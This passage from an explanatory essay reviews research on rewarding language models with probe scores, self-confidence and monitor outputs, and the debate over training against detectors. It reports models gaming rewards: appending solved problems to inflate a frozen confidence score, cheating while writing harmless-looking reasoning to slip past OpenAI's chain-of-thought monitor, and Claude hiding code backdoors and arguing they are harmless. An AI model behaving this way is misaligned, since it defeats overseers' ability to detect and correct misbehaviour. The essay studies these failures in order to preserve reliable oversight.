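A single attempt without selection already succeeds 52 percent of the time, so even a badly damaged probe might have come close to 55 percent. Selection may have stopped helping because the 32 attempts had become more alike, or because the remaining errors were ones the probes can't detect. The second possibility would be an early sign of decoupling, the loss of the link between the score and the fact. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

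The monitoring probes provide better evidence that the policy's representations stayed stable. They read each model's own activations and detected 62 percent of false claims before training and 61 percent after.

The experiment by Prasad and colleagues shows that the policy's representations drifted little when nothing pushed them towards the probes' errors. Yeung and Ramaswamy found the same after 100 steps of training on a verifier's score. In a post on the company's website, Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. Their experiment can't establish this, because a change in the policy's representations would have earned no reward.

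The post also says the frozen copy made it possible to scale up training without the policy learning to evade the probes. Freezing prevents the policy from evading the probes through its activations, but it could still evade them through its text, and only the evaluation can show whether it did. The training worked by that measure, since the share of claims that Gemini judged to be properly handled tripled.

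But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, using the same prompts. The evaluation can therefore expose text that fools only the probes, but a false correction that Gemini accepts could earn a high reward in training and then count as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand to guard against this, but give no error rate.

They also concede that more optimization might change the outcome. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. Over the last 60, proper corrections became more common, but the number of false claims in unmonitored answers rose slightly, from about 15.5 to 15.8. This rise may be noise, and finding out would require a longer run.

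### Confidence as a reward

A model's confidence can also serve as a reward, and it requires no labels at all. Developers read it from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, at the output rather than in the middle layers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model gives token j the probability p_j, the certainty at one position in the text is

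(1/V) × Σ log(1 / (V · p_j))

and the score for an answer is the average over its positions. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a certainty of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. There is no upper limit.

A model's confidence could work as a reward if the model is usually more confident when it is right. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 math problems with GRPO, once rewarding confidence and once rewarding correct answers. The table gives its accuracy on test problems.

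| Reward | Before training | After 10 steps | After the full run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 54.4% | 61.8% | 61.2% |
| Correct answers | 54.4% | 59.6% | 63.6% |

Rewarding confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers. It also raised the model's score on one programming benchmark from 9.3 to 15.3 percent, although the training had not included programming. Rewarding correct answers slightly lowered that score. After training on confidence, the model's confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and did so better than in the model trained on correct answers.

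However, the full run lasted only 58 steps, and all the improvement in mathematics came in the first ten. A run twice as long stayed close to its peak.

### A fixed scorer that failed

The scorer in these runs was the policy itself, so it changed during training. To test whether that mattered, Zhao and colleagues compared it with a scorer fixed at the original model. This fixed scorer is a frozen reader that uses confidence rather than a probe's output as the reward.

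The policy learned to exploit the fixed scorer after about 100 updates of 224 responses each. It answered the question and then appended another, already solved problem. Its responses suddenly became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable with the updated scorer.

The trick works because the score is an average over tokens. Suppose the answer to the real question has 300 tokens with an average certainty of 10, and the policy adds an easy solution of 600 tokens with an average certainty of 13. The average for the whole response rises from 10 to 12, although the answer to the real question is no better.

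Zhao and colleagues conclude that a scorer that changes with the policy prevents such exploitation. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that the updated scorer also becomes more confident about ordinary answers, which reduces the benefit of adding an easy problem. Their results with a larger model suggest the protection is unreliable. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and move on to an unrelated one, and training with the updated scorer made this worse. They got stable training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more responses per problem.

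They also applied direct pressure to the confidence score. Accuracy rose at first, and then the model collapsed. Training was stable under indirect pressure on the same score. Few other experiments include both kinds of pressure. Direct and indirect pressure are harder to separate here than with a probe in the middle layers, because making confident answers more likely also makes the model more confident.

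### Updated scorers that failed

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found that training with an updated scorer can fail too. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and two Qwen3 models on the same set of problems, using self-certainty and two other measures of confidence. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting point. Some runs collapsed.

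They show where the early gain came from by sorting one model's answers to about 500 problems.

| Step | Correct and properly formatted | Correct in any format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

In the first 20 steps the model learned to put its answers in the required format, but its mathematics didn't improve. In the next 20 its mathematics got worse. (The paper puts the last number at 235, but that is the number of wrong answers, and the two totals for step 40 appear to be swapped.)

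Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. They argue that words such as "but" and "wait" often occur where the model is uncertain, so rewarding confidence makes them rarer, and without them the model reconsiders less. These words did become less frequent in all four models they measured. In Qwen3-4B, though, nearly all the fall came in the first 20 steps, so it can't easily explain that model's later decline. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little from the method, but a model with extensive mathematical training kept improving.

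Zhao and colleagues had used the same score, 3-billion-parameter model and problems as Zhang and colleagues, but had seen a plateau rather than a decline. Differences in the prompt might explain this. Zhao and colleagues also lowered the learning rate during each run, so the last steps may have changed the model too little to cause a decline.

Later work supports the more pessimistic result. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared several rewards that models compute from their own confidence or from agreement among their answers. Accuracy always rose and then fell. The timing of the collapse varied between methods and depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices.

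They theorise that all such rewards make a model give its most common answers even more often. Suppose a model gives one answer to each problem 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time, and exactly one of the two is right. If the more common answer is right on 70 percent of problems, the model starts with an accuracy of 54 percent, and always giving the more common answer raises this to 70 percent. If the more common answer is right on only 40 percent of problems, the same change lowers accuracy from 48 to 40 percent.

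Sharpening each problem separately would explain a rise or a fall, but not a rise followed by a fall. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes that the later collapse happens because training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others. Removing one direction of change that the problems shared prevented the collapse in some of its experiments, and restoring that direction caused the collapse. In a neural network, however, the instability moved to another shared direction after the first was removed. The collapse was worse with more training problems, which fits He and colleagues' finding that small training sets avoid it.

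### Why one fixed scorer held

The amount of optimization doesn't explain why Goodfire's fixed probes held up and Zhao and colleagues' fixed scorer failed. Zhao and colleagues' policy exploited the confidence score after about 22,000 responses, while Goodfire's run scored 11.8 million attempts over more than three times as many updates.

The other parts of the reward are a more likely explanation. Goodfire's rules penalise attempts that are too long and give no reward to vague ones, so a policy that appended a solved problem would probably have lost reward. Zhao and colleagues rewarded only confidence and allowed responses of up to 3,072 tokens. Goodfire also capped the probe's score at 0.95, so higher scores earned no extra reward, whereas self-certainty has no maximum.

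The scores also differ in what they measure. Goodfire fitted its correction probe to about 489,000 graded corrections, so its training data covered many ways a correction can fail. The confidence score was not trained to distinguish a solution to the given problem from a solution to some other problem. A correct solution to an easy problem deserves high confidence, so the fixed scorer was measuring confidence accurately when the policy exploited it.

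The exploit may also have been easier to find. If Qwen2.5-3B sometimes continued to a second problem before training, as the 7-billion-parameter model did, reinforcement only had to make an existing behavior more common. A chat model that has to write a short correction has fewer such behaviors for training to reinforce.

No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. Wolf and colleagues' exercise writer also succeeded with a frozen reader and a penalty that didn't depend on the probe. Cundy and Gleave's frozen detector worked when it caught most lies and failed when it missed many. These results suggest that a frozen reader is only as reliable as its scores for the texts the policy can learn to write.

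Updating the reader may keep it closer to what the policy now writes, but it adds no information about which answers are true, so new labels are still needed. Prasad and colleagues propose calling on a more resource-intensive verifier when a probe's confidence is low. This would help with ordinary hard cases, but a policy that has learned to exploit a probe produces text that the probe scores with high confidence. The verifier would therefore also have to check a random sample of the highest-scoring answers.

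## Telling better behaviour from a broken instrument

Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a lie detector flags one of its answers, and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers throughout. If flags become rare, the model may have stopped lying, or the detector may no longer detect its lies. The developer can't tell which from the flag rate alone.

| | Answers that are lies | Lies the detector catches | Alarm rate |
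| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10% | 90% | 9.9% |
| After training, if the model became honest | 0.5% | 90% | 1.4% |
| After training, if the detector went blind | 10% | 5% | 1.4% |

To find out which of these happened, the developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the detector.

### Checking a sample of answers

The most direct check is to take a random sample of answers that the detector passed and find out whether they are true. In 200 such answers, the honest model would average 0.1 lies and the dishonest one about 19, so a small sample would be enough to tell them apart.

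Rare lies could still go undetected, as the rare overrated plans did earlier. If 300 random answers contain no lies, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 percent of answers are lies. The check is also no more reliable than the grader, which matters because Prasad and colleagues used Gemini both to label their probes' training data and to judge the result.

When people can't check real cases, they can plant cases with a known answer. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with a toy programming task that had an easily detected cheat. OpenAI penalised the model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. With the penalty, the model cheated less but still fairly often, and the remaining cheats did not trigger the monitor. OpenAI could see this only because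 it had planted the cheat. The owner of the SmartVault could similarly stage a theft, but would learn only about the kinds of theft that people can stage.

### Reading the new answers with the old model

A developer who has kept a copy of the original model can run the trained model's answers through it and score its activations with the original probe. Suppose a false statement scored 0.27 on the toy truth probe from the first section before training, and now scores 0.95 on the trained model's activations. If the same sentence still scores 0.27 on the original model's activations, training has changed the encoding.

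If a new answer scores 0.95 in both the old and new models, a changed encoding isn't responsible for the high score. The answer may be true, or it may be a falsehood worded in a way that fools the probe. With this test, Yeung and Ramaswamy could have measured how much of their probe's rise came from the stock phrases. The test adds nothing when the reward already came from a frozen reader, as in Goodfire's experiment, because it only repeats the reward calculation. The old model may also lack knowledge the new one has gained.

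The developer can also have the trained model read lies collected before training. If the probe no longer flags them, it is broken, whether or not the model still lies. If the probe does flag them, that is weaker evidence that it works, since a model may encode a lie differently when reading it than when telling it.

### Fitting a new probe

Sometimes the old probe fails but the activations still contain what it used to detect. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) reports such a case. The researchers took chat models that lacked a mechanism for refusing harmful requests and fine-tuned them using a frozen probe for harmful content, with a KL penalty. The models' answers stayed largely harmful. Training had shifted the activations across the probe's fixed decision boundary, but they still encoded harmfulness linearly.

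A shift like this can stop a probe from raising alarms without changing its AUC. Suppose the probe raises an alarm when its score is above 0, and it scores two harmful answers at 3 and 1 and two harmless ones at −1 and −3. If training lowers every score by 4, the harmful answers score −1 and −3 and the harmless ones −5 and −7. The probe still ranks both harmful answers above both harmless ones, but it no longer raises any alarms. Wehner and Fritz suspected something similar in their toxicity experiment. A developer therefore has to check the alarm threshold as well as the AUC.

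Fitting a new probe requires new labels, so developers can't use this check where nobody can tell good answers from bad. It also requires enough bad answers, which a model that has really improved won't produce. If the developer fits a new probe and it fails, the model may no longer represent the difference between its good and bad answers, or may represent it in a way the new probe can't read.

### Keeping a readout in reserve

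A held-out readout needs no new labels after training. The developer fits it beforehand, perhaps on other examples or at another layer, and then keeps it out of the reward. The table shows what it adds to the other checks when the readout used in training gives low readings.

| Sample of answers | Old model reads new answers | Held-out readout | New probe | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
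| Almost all good | Quiet | Quiet | Too few bad answers to fit one | The conduct stopped, except perhaps in rare cases |
| Many bad | Alarms | Quiet or alarms | Works | The encoding changed, and the answers still give the conduct away |
| Many bad | Quiet | Alarms | Works | The new wording fools the training readout but not the other one |
| Many bad | Quiet | Quiet | Works | Both readouts miss information that is still there |
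| Many bad | Quiet | Quiet | Fails | The model no longer registers the fault, or encodes it in a form that linear probes miss |
| Nobody can check | Quiet | Alarms | No labels | The training readout has probably failed |
| Nobody can check | Quiet | Quiet | No labels | Either explanation is possible |

The relevant row for the SmartVault is the last one. How reassuring it is depends on whether the held-out readout would have detected behaviour that the training readout missed.

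### Why similar checks add little

MacDermott's 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* gives an example in which 90 percent of a developer's ideas for training an AI produce a misaligned one. A test passes 90 percent of aligned AIs and 10 percent of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to a misaligned AI's weights is enough to make it pass. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects training to make that change, leaving the chance that the AI is aligned at about 10 percent.

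If the developer instead trains without the penalty, discards any AI that fails and tries another idea, an AI that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. This follows from Bayes' rule, because 9 percent of attempts produce an aligned AI that passes and another 9 percent produce a misaligned AI that passes. The developer would need between five and six attempts on average to get one that passes.

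MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. One stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, and so attracts people who have looked up the translation.

With the same numbers, a second test's value to the developer who discards failures depends on how often it repeats the first test's mistakes. If the second test is just as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, an AI that passes both has a 90 percent chance of being aligned. If it still passes 90 percent of aligned AIs but catches only half of the misaligned ones that passed the first test, the chance is 64 percent. If it always gives the same verdict as the first test, the chance stays at 50 percent, however accurate it looks on its own.

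Two probes fitted to the same labels are likely to make the same mistakes. If the labeller marked false statements as true, both probes would classify those statements as true. Two readouts that make different mistakes at first can also fail together later, because training changes the model they both measure.

A measure can deteriorate even if nobody trains on it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that this can happen to a model's chain of thought when the model is trained against a monitor that sees only its final output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make safe-looking outputs more likely, so training reinforces both. In *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues (2026) found that training against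 a monitor can teach a model to hide dangerous reasoning on tasks it wasn't trained on. Neither experiment used probes, but both are reasons to retest a held-out readout after training.

MacDermott's scheme has limits. If only 1 percent of AIs are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, passing raises the chance that an AI is aligned to just 2 percent. A commenter adds that alignment may be easy, in which case many ideas will work, or so hard that almost none will and trying another won't help. Real developers also use earlier test results to choose what to try next, which gradually turns a test into a training signal. MacDermott accepts this but says overfitting to a validation test is much less of a problem in practice. In a reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many stand-ins for alignment, some of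 which are better used in training and others held in reserve.

### Mowshowitz's rule

Under Mowshowitz's rule, developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on any interpretability technique for analysing that method. Mowshowitz's reason is that the analysis technique, "[T], is how you figure out when the model is misbehaving." The rule rests on Yudkowsky's argument about detectors, but adds that even if training on a probe improved behaviour, the developer would have lost the instrument needed to confirm the improvement.

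Mowshowitz's main evidence is OpenAI's experiment. With little optimization, adding the chain-of-thought monitor to the reward produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before, but with more optimization the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and cheat anyway. Mowshowitz argues that fooling the monitor earns more reward than not cheating but takes longer to learn.

The rule is hard to obey completely, because any use of a monitor's findings that affects a later model applies some pressure. For example, OpenAI says that fixing only the loopholes a monitor finds might push the model towards those the monitor misses, though it had found no evidence of this. Mowshowitz calls the pressure from such techniques precious and asks developers to use it wisely, so he seems to want its use strictly limited rather than banned.

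According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), John Wentworth, who proposed retargeting a model's search, objects even to training on human ratings of outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

### Kokotajlo's condition

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a weaker rule in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. Under it, developers must keep some measure of what the model is really thinking, and must not train on that measure or on "anything remotely similar to it". Kokotajlo sees no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but not on a chain of thought, because desired behaviour in training is only a stand-in for desired behaviour when the stakes are high. Kokotajlo still thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate for the measure to keep, and would ideally keep several.

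This would allow a probe reward if the chain of thought were a different enough measure, but it may not be. In Countdown, the probe reward also changed the model's written reasoning.

Probes are arguably still safer to train on than chain-of-thought monitors, because researchers can keep many probes in reserve and fit new ones later. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning will miss any computation that moves out of it and into the activations. Training on the chain of thought also damages something people can read directly, unlike raw activations. But a probe reward can change the text too, so the first step would be to measure how often probes and chain-of-thought monitors fail on the same answers.

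The April post is more permissive than Kokotajlo. It supports holding some measures back but suggests that, with a diverse enough set, training on all of them might be more likely to produce good behaviour than hidden misbehaviour. A commenter replied that a developer would need a held-out measure to tell which of the two had happened, and should give it up only in an emergency. The post's author compared this to parents, who don't usually avoid teaching a child good behaviour in some situations just to test whether other lessons have generalised, but admitted that the analogy was imperfect.

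### The dispute over Goodfire

On 5 February 2026, Goodfire published *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI* (McGrath, 2026), an essay on using interpretability to control what a model learns. The next day, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) asked whether the company was managing the risks it claimed to know about. One contributor thought Goodfire's idea might differ from the case Mowshowitz had in mind, because it would split the training gradient into meaningful components and apply only the chosen ones. Another answered that this would help only if researchers could interpret every component correctly, because otherwise the pressure would move into the parts they didn't understand. A third compared the idea to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine.

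Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to such criticism with *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Developers always train on some stand-in for what they want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow outputs as that stand-in but forbid internals. Internals may also show things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that someone was watching. Nanda doesn't know whether using internals to train the most advanced models would be good overall, and wants research to find out.

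Bronson Schoen replied that the real objection to training on activations is that it leaves no held-out detector. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought and then the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad signs disappear, there is nothing left to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many instruments, and that breaking one does not necessarily break the others. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or probes for a different concept may still work.

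They also disagree about who has to prove what. Schoen expects companies to use any profitable technique until someone shows that it hides misbehaviour, and thinks this is the wrong way round. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily test for hidden misbehaviour, but would also have to show that the technique had failed at its purpose or that the instrument it broke was useful. Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector and thinks interpretability has so far proved useful only for catching misuse. If Nanda is right, keeping today's probes out of training protects less than Mowshowitz supposes, although it might still protect more reliable probes built later.

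People disagreed about how soon companies might do this. Nanda first argued that adding internals to a large company's training system would be so much trouble that companies would do it only for a major gain. When a commenter asked why a company couldn't just add a probe's score to the reward late in training, Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying". The estimate in a later reply was a few days of work at most.

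### Conditions for training on internals

Few people defend training on internals without conditions, one of which is that good conduct should be easy for the model to learn. Training tends to produce whatever rewarded behaviour is easiest to learn, so Nanda argues that a probe need not be unbreakable if honest behaviour is an easier way to earn the reward than breaking the probe. Cundy and Gleave's results fit this, since their policies lied when undetected lies earned the most reward and were easy to find. Similarly, an abstract by Kaufmann and colleagues, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, reports that rewards on a model's chain of thought made it less informative to a monitor when they conflicted with the reward on the output. However, developers most want a detector when the main reward favours misconduct.

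Nanda would also keep the probe fixed during training, so that the developer has a good chance of fitting a new one afterwards. Refitting it every hundred steps might teach the model to encode the concept in ways that no probe can read. A commenter objected that a model which has moved a concept from one linear direction to another is not obviously more likely to make it unreadable next time. Nanda replied that each refit adds pressure against the concept being readable at all. Nanda admits that regular refitting would probably also make the training more effective. The harmfulness experiment shows the drawback of a fixed probe, which left the models' answers largely harmful.

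Another proposal is to combine several different monitors. The April post cites an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when the monitor was given only the code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor was also given the reasoning. When Anthropic trained it against both monitors, reasoning no longer helped it succeed without alerting the second one. The post also reports the objection that OpenAI's monitor, in its own experiment, was given the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model only had to hide its intentions. A monitor given both might have made honest work the easier option.

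Developers can also respond to an alarm without penalising the answer. They can fix the loophole, discard the answer, or write a general principle against that kind of misconduct and train the model to follow it. According to the post, training on a principle is likely to produce less hidden misbehaviour than a simple penalty. If the alarm shows that a model is scheming against its developers, the post recommends not deploying it.

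*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* (2025) proposes stricter terms, under which developers should trust a model trained on its internals no more than the version from before that training, run their evaluations on the older version, and make it as widely available as the new one. The reasoning, which is close to Yudkowsky's, is that over many rounds of training, the bad behaviour that survives is the kind the instrument misses. These terms would preserve a usable instrument, but evaluating the old version can't reveal faults that appeared later.

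### What developers say they do

AI companies' published norms mostly concern chains of thought. In its 2025 paper, OpenAI recommended against strong optimization pressure on them, and according to a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic had the same policy. In its January 2026 *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that developers publish tests of how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and, all else equal, avoid training it to "look nice". The Forum describes such monitoring as one of several layers of defence, most effective against harms that require complex reasoning.

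There is less to report about activations. Nanda says the convention is to allow training on behaviour, discourage training on chains of thought, and not bother with internals. Nanda also describes the use of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards as still experimental. Goodfire says it runs its reward probes on a frozen copy of the model.

A developer with a policy against training on a measure may still do so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed chains of thought to the training signal in several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had already found another error of this kind in Opus 4.6, affecting far fewer training episodes. Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed too, apparently because the company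 had not clearly prioritised preventing it. A similar mistake could bring a reserved probe into training, and the developer would then treat the probe's failure to detect anything as independent evidence of better behaviour.
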